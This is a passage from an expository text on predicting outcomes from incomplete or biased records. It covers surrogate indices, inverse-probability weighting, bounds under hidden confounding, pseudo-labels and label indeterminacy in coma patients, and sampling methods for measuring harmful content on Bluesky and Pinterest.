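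The same problem appeared in real data from a retailer's email experiment with 64,000 customers, where website visits stood in for purchases. The emails brought in more visitors, but visitors who had received an email were also more likely to buy something than those who hadn't (6.4% compared with 5.4%). Chen hid 80% of the purchase outcomes at random and estimated the effect from the rest, repeating this 500 times. The surrogate index underestimated the effect by 25% on average, but the check raised a warning in only 11% of the repetitions. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, the surrogate index underestimated the effect by almost half, and the check detected the problem every time.

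### Good decisions from biased estimates

A designer may not need an accurate estimate if the model is only used to choose between actions. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) point out in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that a company deciding whether to send someone an offer needs to know only whether its effect exceeds its cost. Suppose an offer raises a customer's chance of buying by 3 percentage points and is worth sending if the effect is above 1 point. An unbiased estimate with a typical sampling error of 3 points would fall below the threshold about 25% of the time, leading to the wrong decision. An estimate that is too low by 1 point on average, but has a sampling error of only half a point, would lead to the wrong decision about 2% of the time. But if the bias grew to 2.5 points, the second estimate would lead to the wrong decision 84% of the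 time, and collecting more data would raise that percentage.

The same reasoning can justify predicting an outcome when the goal is to learn how an action would change it. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2019) explain in *Causal Classification* that an estimated effect often depends on two predictions, one with the action and one without it, and each adds sampling error. A single outcome prediction is a biased estimate of the effect but can have less sampling error.

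Fernández-Loría and Provost tested this on data from the advertising platform Criteo, which had shown ads to a random 85% of about 14 million users. One model estimated how much an ad would increase each person's chance of making a purchase or other "conversion". The other predicted who would convert without seeing an ad, and was trained only on people who had not seen one. The second model had less than a sixth as much training data, but it chose people at least as well, whatever share of users the advertiser targeted. Chen's surrogate index missed almost half of the average effect in the same experiment. The two analyses used different stand-ins, but together they illustrate that a stand-in can be good enough for choosing people and still be poor for measuring an effect.

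The researchers give three conditions that favour outcome prediction: people with high predicted outcomes also tend to respond more to the action, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the decision-maker uses the predictions only to rank people. The first condition can fail when a company tries to keep customers from leaving. Those most likely to leave may not be the easiest to persuade, and contacting some customers can make them more likely to leave.

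Stand-ins can also help a company choose between products, but they can lead to more harmful mistakes. Chen simulated a company that ran 200 small experiments and launched every change with a significant positive estimate. With 20% of outcomes known, the company missed 84% of the possible gain if it used only those outcomes, 74% with PPI++ and 41% with the surrogate index. When Chen made the stand-in point in the wrong direction in a tenth of the experiments, the company missed 55% with the surrogate index and 72% with PPI++. But harmful launches with the surrogate index rose from 0.23 to 3.16 per 200 experiments, while those with PPI++ stayed below one. A shop may accept more harmful launches in return for a larger total gain more readily than a hospital would.

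### The case against predicting at all

The better of two targets may still be a poor basis for decisions. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the class of systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems and examined eight closely, including COMPAS, the Allegheny County child-welfare tool and the algorithm that predicted health spending. They argue that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids seven recurring flaws.

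Two of these flaws involve errors like those compared above. The target may not match what the decision-maker cares about, and the training cases may not resemble the people the system will assess. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about release before trial, uses data from 1.5 million cases in 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the violent reoffending rate is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its risk thresholds lead to too many detentions.

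A better target would still leave the other flaws. A correct prediction can lead to a harmful decision, for example if a higher bail makes someone more likely to reoffend. Some events are hard to predict from any data. The health software company Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, but a later study measured 0.63. A system may work worse for some groups than others, and people may change their behaviour to get a better score. They may also have no effective way to challenge a decision. Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm when they wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data.

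The clinic example supports part of this objection. If the clinic could test 1,000 of its 2,000 patients, it would find 68 ill people using a model trained on the tested patients, about 134 by choosing at random, and 200 using the model trained on the severe form. But its doctors would find 230 by testing the 100 patients with the symptom and 900 people from group B, so the clinic would do best to keep their method. Comparing only the two targets would not show this.

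One reply is that the objection is narrower than it may seem. It concerns predictions about the future, so it doesn't directly apply to a model that detects a heart attack already under way. Under the objection, developers can also still justify a particular system. Wang and colleagues' point that predictions may not lead to good decisions is a strong reason for caution, but Fernández-Loría and Provost had already described conditions under which outcome predictions do help choose an action. Their main example is advertising, where a company can assign ads at random to check the result and mistakes do little harm. Courts and child-welfare agencies can rarely experiment so freely.

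Defenders of a model can also reply that rejecting it does not remove prediction from the decision. A judge who sets bail still has to predict what the defendant will do, and may be less consistent than the model and no easier to challenge. This is a good reason to compare a model with the people it would replace, but it doesn't show that the model would do better.

That comparison is more important given the 2024 journal version of the objection, in which Wang and colleagues argue that such systems fail on their own terms, so evidence about a system's results can count for or against it. All four critics later co-wrote the paper by Liu and colleagues that cites the Georgia State trial, where data-guided advising raised graduation rates. The trial measured student outcomes, which a test of predictive accuracy would not have done. But it tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much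 of the gain came from the data and how much from the advice.

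## Estimating or collecting the missing outcomes

Designers can keep the outcome of interest as the target, rather than narrow it, and fill gaps in the record by estimating the missing outcomes or collecting some of them. Every estimation method relies on an assumption about the cases with unrecorded outcomes, and each assumption can fail in a different way.

### Giving rarely tested patients more weight

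*Inverse-probability weighting* uses the recorded outcomes and each case's chance of entering the record. If a patient had a one in ten chance of a test, that patient's result counts for ten patients. The estimated illness rate among *N* patients is

(1/*N*) Σ *D*<sub>i</sub> *Y*<sub>i</sub> / *e*(*X*<sub>i</sub>),

where *D*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if doctors tested patient *i* and 0 if they didn't, *Y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the patient is ill, and *e*(*X*<sub>i</sub>) is the chance of a test for someone with characteristics *X*<sub>i</sub>. Suppose that 1,000 patients' files show whether they have a cough.

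| | Patients | Tested | Ill among the tested | Weight | Estimated ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 200 | 100 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| No cough | 800 | 80 | 4 | 10 | 40 |

Of the 180 tested patients, 34 are ill, a rate of 19%. The weighted estimate is 100 ill patients out of 1,000, or 10%. To train a model with these weights, programmers multiply its error on each tested patient by that patient's weight.

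The method needs overlap and ignorability, and it becomes unstable when some patients have very little chance of being tested. If doctors had tested only 8 of the 800 patients without a cough, each result would count for 100 patients. With a true illness rate of 5%, all eight would be healthy about two thirds of the time, and the clinic would conclude that nobody without a cough was ill. If at least one of the eight were ill, the clinic would estimate at least 100 ill patients, when the true number is 40. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* notes that such small chances are common when doctors follow a sharp rule, such as testing only patients with certain symptoms.

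*Doubly robust* methods combine the weights with a second model that predicts the outcome. They estimate an average correctly if either the weights or the predictions are right. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) builds on these methods to evaluate a model for a population with no observed outcomes. But if doctors act on information that isn't in the files, the weights and the predictions will usually both be wrong, because that information affects who gets tested and how ill the tested patients are.

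### Settling for a range

A designer who suspects hidden information can calculate a range for the true rate instead of a single figure. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that assuming a limit on how much outcome rates can differ between recorded and unrecorded cases also limits the true rate. Without such a limit, the range is very wide. In group A of the earlier clinic example, doctors tested 100 of the 1,000 patients and found 50 ill, so the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

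Lenders can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much refused applicants differ from accepted ones. Suppose a bank refuses half of its applicants, and 10% of those it accepts default. If refused applicants would default at least as often as accepted ones but no more than twice as often, the overall rate is between 10% and 15%. Rambachan and colleagues applied such limits to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, and found that the choice of limit changed which applicants looked risky. When they ignored hidden information, an existing credit score also appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how much hidden information would eliminate that difference. Nobody can tell from the data whether the true amount is that large, but people who know how the bank makes decisions may be able to judge.

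Random assignment gives a range with less guesswork. Suppose one doctor tests 90% of her patients, and 10% of all her patients test positive. The illness rate among her patients must be between 10% and 20%. If patients are assigned to doctors at random, the same range applies to the patients of colleagues who test far fewer people. This works best when at least one decision-maker tests, releases or lends to nearly everyone.

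A fully recorded stand-in can also limit the range. Here the assumption is that, among patients with the same characteristics, the stand-in matches the true outcome equally often in tested and untested patients. Call this share of matches *a*, and let *q* be the share of untested patients with a positive stand-in. If *q* ≤ *a* and *a* + *q* ≤ 1, the illness rate among the untested, *r*<sub>0</sub>, satisfies

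1 − *a* − *q* ≤ *r*<sub>0</sub> ≤ 1 − *a* + *q*.

If *a* is 90% and *q* is 4%, the rate is between 6% and 14%. The stand-in is wrong for 10% of untested patients and positive for 4%. If all of its positives are false alarms, the other 6% it got wrong are ill patients it missed, so the rate is 6%. If all of its positives are correct, the full 10% are ill patients it missed, and adding the 4% it identified makes 14%.

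The clinic example shows how this can fail. Suppose that all ten patients in group A with the severe form of the illness were among the 100 whom doctors tested. The blood test for the severe form then matches the diagnosis in 60 of those 100 patients (the ten severe cases and the 50 healthy people). No untested patient has the severe form, so *q* is zero and both ends of the range are 40%, but the true rate is 2%. The doctors had chosen to test people who were likely to be ill, so the blood test missed far more illness among tested patients than among untested ones. A narrow range therefore doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

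The decision can also change how well a stand-in works. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the audit in which medical spending stood in for patients' needs. Among patients outside the care management programme, 37% of those without high need had high spending, and 39% of those with high need did not. Among enrolled patients, these error rates were 64% and 13%, probably because closer supervision leads to more spending.

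A designer who knows the stand-in's error rates can convert its rate into the true rate by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. Suppose 50% of enrolled patients have high needs and 75.5% have high costs. The conversion correctly gives 50% with the enrolled patients' own error rates, but 160% with the other patients' error rates. A rate above 100% is obviously wrong, but a smaller mismatch in error rates would produce a wrong number that looks plausible.

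### Adding facts from outside the record

Sometimes a designer knows something about the whole population that the selective record doesn't show. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, model illness and testing together. Each person has a risk score *r* = *Xβ* + *Z*, where *X* is the recorded information and *Z* is everything else that affects risk. The chance of illness is σ(*r*), and the chance of a test is σ(*αr* + *Xγ*), where σ converts any number into a probability. *α* measures how strongly testing depends on risk, and *γ* captures other influences on testing, such as a screening policy based on age.

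Many combinations of these numbers fit the same record, so the researchers add two constraints. The *prevalence constraint* fixes the overall illness rate at a figure from public health statistics. The *expertise constraint* sets some entries of *γ* to zero. For example, this may mean assuming that a woman's height affects her chance of a cancer test only through her risk of cancer.

The researchers tried this on 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health research database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those. The researchers constrained the overall rate to 2%. Tested women with cancer make up about 1.5% of the whole group, which leaves about 0.5% for untested women with cancer, or a rate of about 1% in the untested half. Without the constraint, the rate among untested women could be almost anything.

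The prevalence constraint also brought the model's estimates closer to the known pattern of risk by age. Britain invites women for routine screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have a mammogram are often at unusually high risk. Without the constraint, the model estimated that risk first rises with age and then falls.

The researchers checked the predictions for untested women using those who attended a later visit. Cancer was more common in the fifth with the highest predicted risk (4.1%) than in the fifth with the lowest (1.6%), and the AUC was 0.63, the same as for tested women. This is encouraging, although women who return may differ from those who don't. The estimated level of risk is less certain than the ranking. Only 0.05% of untested women had a cancer diagnosis on file, so their estimated rate of about 1% comes mostly from the constraint. If 2% is too high for the volunteers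 in this database, the model will overestimate the risk for untested women.

### Pseudo-labels for undertested groups

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* describes a method for records that count untested patients as healthy. It replaces these assumed negatives with estimates, known as *pseudo-labels*. Programmers first train one model to predict illness from the tested patients and another to predict who gets a test. They then repeat two steps until the results settle:

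1. Keep the real result for each tested patient, and give each untested patient the illness model's current estimate.
2. Retrain the illness model on these labels, with an extra penalty if its estimate times the patient's chance of a test is far from the recorded label, which is zero for untested patients.

The penalty lowers the estimates most for untested patients who had a good chance of being tested. For example, two untested patients might both have a pseudo-label of 30%, but one had a 90% chance of a test and the other a 10% chance. If the model could fit each patient separately, the first round would lower the estimate to about 24% for the patient with the 90% chance, but only to about 29% for the other. Patients whom doctors tend to overlook therefore move up the ranking.

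The method assumes that the recorded characteristics are enough to predict illness and that, among patients with the same characteristics, group membership affects testing but not illness. It also can't learn anything about patients who had no chance of being tested, because the penalty doesn't change their pseudo-labels.

In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of patients and were twice as likely to test one group as the other. The new method had a median AUC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.815 of a simpler model trained only on tested patients. But the new method was more reliable across different simulated diseases, with a worst AUC of 0.768 compared with 0.623 for the simpler model.

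The researchers also used records of 5,301 hospital patients. Doctors had tested about 90% of them for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the researchers hid some of the results to imitate biased testing. The method's median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the results, while the best alternative reached 0.593. These results suggest that pseudo-labels can recover much of the lost ranking accuracy when doctors' choices depend on recorded information. In both the simulations and the sepsis data, the researchers generated the testing decisions from recorded information, so neither experiment tests what happens when doctors act on information missing from the records.

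### Testing a small random share

A designer can avoid most of these assumptions by collecting outcomes for a random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unrecorded. Suppose the clinic in the earlier example lets doctors choose whom to test in group A as before, but also tests a random tenth of the 900 patients they leave out. The 90 extra tests would find about two ill patients, each of whom counts as ten in the estimate. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average 6.8%, the true rate, with a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points. By comparison, selection bias in the original record was 43.2 points, and the target gap for the severe form was 5.8 points.

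This works because a lottery satisfies both conditions for reweighting. Every patient the doctors decide not to test still has some chance of a test, and that chance can't depend on pain, appearance or anything else missing from the files. The clinic also sets the probability, so it doesn't need to model its doctors' decisions. It does need to record which tests came from the lottery, so that it knows which patients count as ten and which count as one.

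Weighting matters here too. If the clinic added the 90 new results to its data without weighting them, it would count about 52 ill patients among the 190 tested. That rate of 27% is four times the true rate.

The same sample can show how well any model ranks the patients whom doctors don't test, how large the target gap is for a narrower target, and whether an assumed range or constraint was reasonable. This still requires that the tests are accurate, that future patients resemble these ones, and that the people chosen agree to be tested, since selection bias returns if the sickest patients decline.

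The main drawback of random testing is that rare outcomes require many tests. To estimate a rate of 2% with a typical error of a fifth of the rate, a hospital needs about 1,200 random tests. For a rate of 0.1%, it needs about 25,000. The hospital can reduce this number by giving patients whose risk is higher or less certain a better chance of selection, as long as it knows each patient's chance and none is zero.

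Collecting missing outcomes can also do harm. A hospital could offer a random sample of patients a blood test, but it would be hard to justify inserting a catheter into the hearts of people with no sign of disease. A lender could make small loans to a random 1% of the people it would normally refuse and accept the extra defaults. A court that released a random sample of high-risk defendants would put other people at risk. It might still randomise among borderline defendants, whom some judges would release and others wouldn't, but it would learn little about the rest.

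### Combining a stand-in with a sample of true outcomes

A fully recorded stand-in can make a small sample of true outcomes go further. Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes*, describe a way to do this for experiments, such as comparing two chatbots when people have time to rate only some of the replies. An automated judge scores every reply, and a model learns from the rated replies to predict the human rating from that score and other information. For a single average, the basic calculation is the mean over all replies of

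*m*(*X*, *S*) + (*R*/ρ) × [*Y* − *m*(*X*, *S*)],

where *S* is the automated score, *m* is the predicted human rating, *Y* is the actual one, *R* is 1 if a person rated the reply and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the chance that someone would rate it.

Suppose an automated judge predicts that people would mark 30% of all replies as poor. On a random sample with human ratings, it predicted 28%, but people marked 22% as poor. The judge overestimated by 6 points on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all replies is 24%. If the designer sets ρ, and programmers don't use the same ratings to train the judge and to correct its estimate, this correction removes the bias even when the judge is badly wrong, although the estimate is then less precise.

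A stand-in helps more when it gives more information about the missing outcome. Hirata and colleagues compared two language models on 695 prompts with 200 human ratings, using scores from GPT-4 Turbo as the stand-in. Adding the scores reduced the mean squared error by 10% to 22%. In an HIV trial, they used patients' immune cell counts at 20 weeks to help estimate the counts at 96 weeks, which were missing for 400 of 1,054 patients. The early counts reduced the standard error by at most 5%.

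In the HIV trial, nobody chose at random whose later counts would be missing, so the method needs an assumption that Wang (2026) states for a similar method in *Efficient Transported Distributional and Quantile Treatment Effects with Surrogate-Assisted Missing Primary Outcomes*. Whether the later outcome is recorded may depend on the treatment, the person's characteristics and the early measure, but among people who are alike in all three, it must not depend on the outcome itself. In a job-training study, the early measure might be earnings after a few months. If people who later find well-paid work abroad disappear from the tax records, the assumption fails and the estimate will be too low.

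The true outcomes may also come from a specialised study, another institution or an earlier period. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) considers using such outcomes to evaluate a model trained on plentiful stand-in labels. The evaluation requires people with the same recorded characteristics to have the same risk in both settings. This may not hold, since doctors at two institutions in Bastani's diabetes example used the same diagnosis differently.

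### Outcomes that nobody can ever learn

No extra testing can reveal whether a patient who died after doctors withdrew life support would have recovered. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 patients at an American hospital who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest. For 1,026 of them, the records show whether they recovered. The other 1,650 died after doctors withdrew life support.

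Schoeffer and colleagues had an unusually good source of estimates for the missing outcomes. For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had 38 leading experts review patients who died after treatment was withdrawn. Over two years of one-hour video sessions, the experts independently estimated each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Schoeffer and colleagues used three estimates for each of 1,428 patients.

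They then trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the withdrawn patients. All ten had an AUC between 0.921 and 0.927 on patients with known outcomes. The table shows seven of them. Its last column uses a threshold of 1% because doctors often use that figure when deciding whether to continue treatment.

| Treatment of withdrawn patients in training | AUC, known outcomes | Withdrawn patients with a predicted recovery chance of at most 1% |
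|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out and reweight the others | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known one | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use all three experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Add only those whom all experts gave at most a 1% chance, and reweight | 0.921 | 42.7% |

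The models' predictions also differed for individual patients. For 323 withdrawn patients, about a fifth of the group, at least one model predicted a recovery chance of at most 1% and another predicted more than 10%. Rescaling the predictions would not resolve this, because the models also ranked patients differently. Seventy-four withdrawn patients were in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's. One patient had a predicted chance of over 70% from the model that learned from the most optimistic expert, but below 5% from the model that copied outcomes from similar patients. For another patient, the second model's prediction was the higher one.

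Each method relies on an assumption that is false or impossible to check. Reweighting fails because doctors almost always withdraw treatment when they see certain signs of brain damage, and because they act on conversations with the family, which aren't in the data. Assuming that every withdrawal was correct defeats the purpose of a model meant to improve those decisions. The experts may be wrong even when they agree.

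Part of the spread comes from how the researchers turned the experts' estimates into numbers. The experts picked from seven categories, and the researchers used the top of each range, so "1% to 5%" became 5%. This pushes the expert-based predictions above the 1% threshold. But the methods that didn't use expert estimates also differed widely, from 23.4% to 52.0%.

A follow-up study, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, shows that the AUC on patients with known outcomes reveals little about a model's predictions for other patients. It compared a neural network trained only on known outcomes with one trained to stay close to the experts' estimates for patients whose outcomes were unknowable. The networks' AUCs on patients with known outcomes were 0.882 and 0.884. For patients with unknowable outcomes, the first network's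 predictions differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and the second's by 5.

But this agreement came with larger errors on known outcomes. The second network's mean squared error was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first network and 0.25 for predicting a 50% chance for everyone. About two thirds of these patients had recovered, and the second network's predicted probabilities of recovery were far too low. It still ranked the patients well, so a hospital that compared only AUCs would have seen no difference between the two networks.

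### Self-fulfilling predictions

Predictions about recovery can be self-fulfilling. Suppose 100 patients have the same test results, and 20 of them would recover if kept on life support. Doctors think such patients have little hope and withdraw life support from 90. Two of the other ten recover. If the hospital counts every death as a failure to recover, its records show a 2% recovery rate, and a model trained on them will predict 2%. If doctors trust that prediction and withdraw life support from all of the next 100 patients, none will recover, and the model will look even more accurate.

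Lenders can have a similar problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives an example in which every applicant would repay, but the lender's first model rejects 90% of them. The accepted applicants all repay, and they all share a characteristic that the rejected applicants lack. After retraining, the model links that characteristic to repayment more strongly and gives the rejected applicants even lower scores, but the lender has no records showing that those scores are wrong.

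The proposed remedy is to keep refused applicants in the training data and give each one a range of possible repayment rates. The model then learns to limit its errors in roughly the worst case within those ranges. This limits how far each retrained model can be from the one that complete records would have produced. The limit tightens as the lender accepts more people or can justify narrower ranges. In a simulated lending market, the method produced results close to those of training with every outcome known. But if the lender knows nothing about the people it refused, their ranges run from 0% to 100% and the guarantee is weak.

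Lenders can also collect missing outcomes by approving a few loans at random, but no hospital could randomly choose patients to keep on life support against their families' wishes. Hospitals do differ in how readily they withdraw treatment, so a hospital that waits longer may have late recoveries that other hospitals never observe. But its patients may also differ from those elsewhere, and some patients would have treatment withdrawn almost anywhere.

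### Predicting something knowable instead

Schoeffer and colleagues recommend predicting something that doctors can verify and that still helps them decide. A system could show how experts assessed similar patients, or predict whether a panel would agree. It could also flag patients whose predictions depend heavily on how the developers handled the missing outcomes, so that doctors seek a second opinion.

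A hospital could test a model of expert opinion by asking a new panel to review new patients, but it can never fully test a model of recovery under continued treatment. It could also use the model of expert opinion to notice when a doctor is more pessimistic than most specialists would be.

But families want to know whether the patient could wake up, and a prediction of expert opinion doesn't directly answer that. If specialists underestimate some patients' chances, an accurate model of their opinions will repeat the error, and more data on those opinions won't reveal it. Predicting opinions therefore solves the problem of missing labels, but nobody can measure the gap between those opinions and the patients' actual potential to recover. Doctors may also read "most experts would expect no recovery" as "this patient will not recover", so Schoeffer and colleagues want systems to state clearly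 what they predict and how it differs from what the doctor needs to know.

Showing the disagreement between models loses less, because the prediction is still about recovery. For the 323 patients with conflicting predictions, a doctor would see that the estimate depends on assumptions nobody can check. That would be a reason not to withdraw treatment based on a single score, though it wouldn't settle whether to continue it.

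## Content moderation: reports, rule violations and harm

Social media companies want to find posts that harm people, but they rarely learn whether a particular post harmed anyone. They know which posts users reported and which ones moderators acted on, and they can have reviewers check other posts against written rules. A company that trains a model to find harmful posts can use any of these as its target.

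### Five possible targets

The table lists the main options, from the most completely recorded to the least.

| Target | Who creates the record | Harmful posts missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| A user reported the post | Users | Those that nobody who saw them reported |
| A moderator acted on it | The company's staff and software | Those that nobody flagged, or that a moderator wrongly left alone |
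| A reviewer finds that it breaks a written rule | Trained reviewers | Those that nobody reviewed, or that break no rule |
| Annotators call it toxic | Researchers and their annotators | Nearly all those outside research datasets |
| It harmed someone | Almost nobody, apart from surveys | Nearly all |

Platforms record whether each post was reported and whether a moderator acted on it, so both of these targets are fully recorded. But it is a mistake to treat every unreported post as harmless, because people don't report all harmful content. In 2019, Facebook said that people see harmful content because the company may detect it too late, take time to review it, wrongly leave it up, or never hear about it. Facebook also said that, in some cases, content that nobody detects or reports is a bigger problem than slow removal.

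A reviewer can judge whether a post breaks a written rule even if nobody complained about it. But no company can have people review every post, so this target has selective labels unless the company picks posts for review at random.

Another common target is whether annotators call a post toxic or offensive. These judgments exist only for the posts in a dataset. OLID, a well-known dataset, had 14,046 tweets after Mazzoni and Failla (2026) removed duplicates and contradictory labels for *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*.

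Raters also disagree. Resnick, Wu and Park (2023), in *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, consider a post that 70 of 100 trained raters would call harmful. If harm is an objective fact and the post is harmful, the other 30 raters are wrong, and such mistakes can distort the count of harmful posts. Suppose raters recognise 70% of harmful posts and wrongly object to 10% of harmless ones. If half of all posts are harmful, only 40% of the labels will be "harmful". If harm is a matter of opinion, the 40% needs no correction, but it measures how often raters object to a post.

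Records of harm mostly describe people, not posts. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 10,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, in which 61% said they had seen violent content on social media, down from 70% a year earlier. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, Meta asked almost 240,000 Instagram users whether they had experienced any of 22 kinds of online harm. Neither survey can provide a label for a particular post, and a child who sees violence isn't necessarily harmed by it.

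### Why reports miss serious harm

A platform receives a report only if someone sees the content, objects to it and takes the trouble to say so, which means some of the most serious harms may go unreported.

In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust online to abuse them. The adult won't report the conversation, and the child may not recognise the danger or may be too frightened to tell anyone. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, suggest that software on the child's device could look for language associated with grooming, warn the child and encourage them to report the conversation. When offenders exchange images of abuse, nobody in the conversation has a reason to report it.

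Other content goes unreported because some users seek it out. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) note this in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures violations of its rules. For example, someone who searches for posts that encourage self-harm is unlikely to report them, and may be among the people those posts endanger most. Across Pinterest's policies, the number of confirmed reports was only weakly correlated with how often users saw violating content.

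A model trained on reports would therefore learn mainly to predict which posts upset people who didn't want to see them. It would probably be better at finding insults aimed at strangers than self-harm posts shared among people who look for them.

### What Bluesky's moderators miss

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes its moderation decisions. It attaches labels such as "porn", "rude" or "threat" to posts, and a user's settings determine whether the app hides a labelled post, shows a warning or just displays the label. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) studied 10.6 million of these labels from 2025.

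The median delay before a post received a label was 8.4 days for rudeness but only seconds for pornography (7.1 in the paper's introduction, 5.5 in its detailed results). This difference suggests that software applies the pornography labels and people apply the rudeness labels, and Bluesky's transparency report confirms this.

The researchers then checked 1,000 labelled posts and judged 83.7% of them unsafe, a figure known as the labels' *precision*. They had drawn about 111 posts for each of nine labels, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it raises precision to about 95%, because most labels are for pornography and the researchers agreed with every pornography label they checked. For rudeness, precision was 50.9%. Nearly all the posts labelled rude were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation, so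 Bluesky's moderators may have been right in some of the cases where the researchers disagreed.

*Recall*, also called sensitivity, is here the share of unsafe posts that Bluesky labelled. To measure it, the researchers read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them unsafe. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27, a recall of 22.2%. With so few unsafe posts, the true figure could plausibly be from about 10% to 40%. All six had labels that Bluesky applies automatically, and its software missed four other posts of those kinds. The remaining 17, none of which had a label, were of kinds that Bluesky leaves to human moderators, who mostly see posts that someone has reported or software has flagged.

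Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, also released in September 2026, judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe. Singh and colleagues almost certainly used the same posts, so this is unlikely to be independent confirmation of their result. Six researchers worked on both studies. Each study also included 1,000 labelled posts, of which people judged 83.7% unsafe. In both, a third person settled disagreements about 173 posts (10 random and 163 labelled in the study by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues).

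The second paper gives Bluesky's recall as 0.12 when it compares Bluesky with AI models. Its figures are consistent with three of 24 unsafe posts being labelled, so that comparison probably leaves out a few posts, a small change that nearly halved the recall.

Majumdar and colleagues also looked for posts that Bluesky was likely to have missed. For each labelled post, they found the most similar unlabelled post among 40 million others. They judged 34.6% of these matches unsafe. The figure doesn't apply to Bluesky as a whole, because the search targeted likely mistakes. But a model trained on Bluesky's labels would learn to treat all these matches as safe.

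Such a model would also misestimate how common different harms are, because most abusive replies would enter the training data as harmless. The kinds of harm that people label by hand made up 17 of the 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, but only about 4% of the harm labels that Bluesky applied in 2025. Even with a sample this small, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

### Measuring violations from a sample of views

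Checking random posts avoids the bias in reports, but it takes many checks to find enough violations when they are rare. Companies can instead check suspicious-looking posts at a higher rate and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

They commonly use this method to estimate *prevalence*, which Meta's *Prevalence* defines as the percentage of all views that are views of violating content. A post that a million people see therefore counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees. If *C*<sub>j</sub> is the number of views of post *j*, and *Y*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, prevalence is

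Σ *C*<sub>j</sub> *Y*<sub>j</sub> / Σ *C*<sub>j</sub>.

Suppose a platform has a million views in a day, and an existing model gives 10,000 of them a high risk score. Reviewers check 10% of the high-score views and 0.1% of the others.

| | Low-score views | High-score views |
|---|---|---|
| Total views | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Views checked | 990 | 1,000 |
| Violations found | 1 | 200 |
| Views that each checked view represents | 1,000 | 10 |
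| Estimated violating views | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The weighted estimate is 3,000 violating views out of a million, or 0.3%. Without weights, the estimate would be 10%, from 201 violations in 1,990 reviewed views. The method is inverse-probability weighting, with probabilities that the company sets itself.

A third of the estimate comes from one low-score view. If reviewers had found no violations among the low-score views, the estimate would have been 0.2%, and if they had found two, it would have been 0.4%. A simple random sample of 1,990 views would have been almost as precise, because this company used too many of its checks on high-score views. But checking only high-score views would have been worse, since the company would have missed a third of the violations no matter how many views it checked.

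Pinterest uses a more refined version every day. Dobi and colleagues give each post the weight

*w*<sub>j</sub> = *C*<sub>j</sub><sup>ν</sup> (*s*<sub>j</sub><sup>γ</sup> + ε),

where *s*<sub>j</sub> is a risk score from an existing safety model. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small number ε ensures that every post with views has some chance. The chance of picking a post on each draw, *p*<sub>j</sub>, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A language model checks the selected posts against the written policy, and the estimated prevalence is

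Σ (*C*<sub>j</sub> *Y*<sub>j</sub> / *p*<sub>j</sub>) / Σ (*C*<sub>j</sub> / *p*<sub>j</sub>),

where both sums cover only the selected posts. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. The views then cancel out, and each selected post counts roughly in inverse proportion to its risk score.

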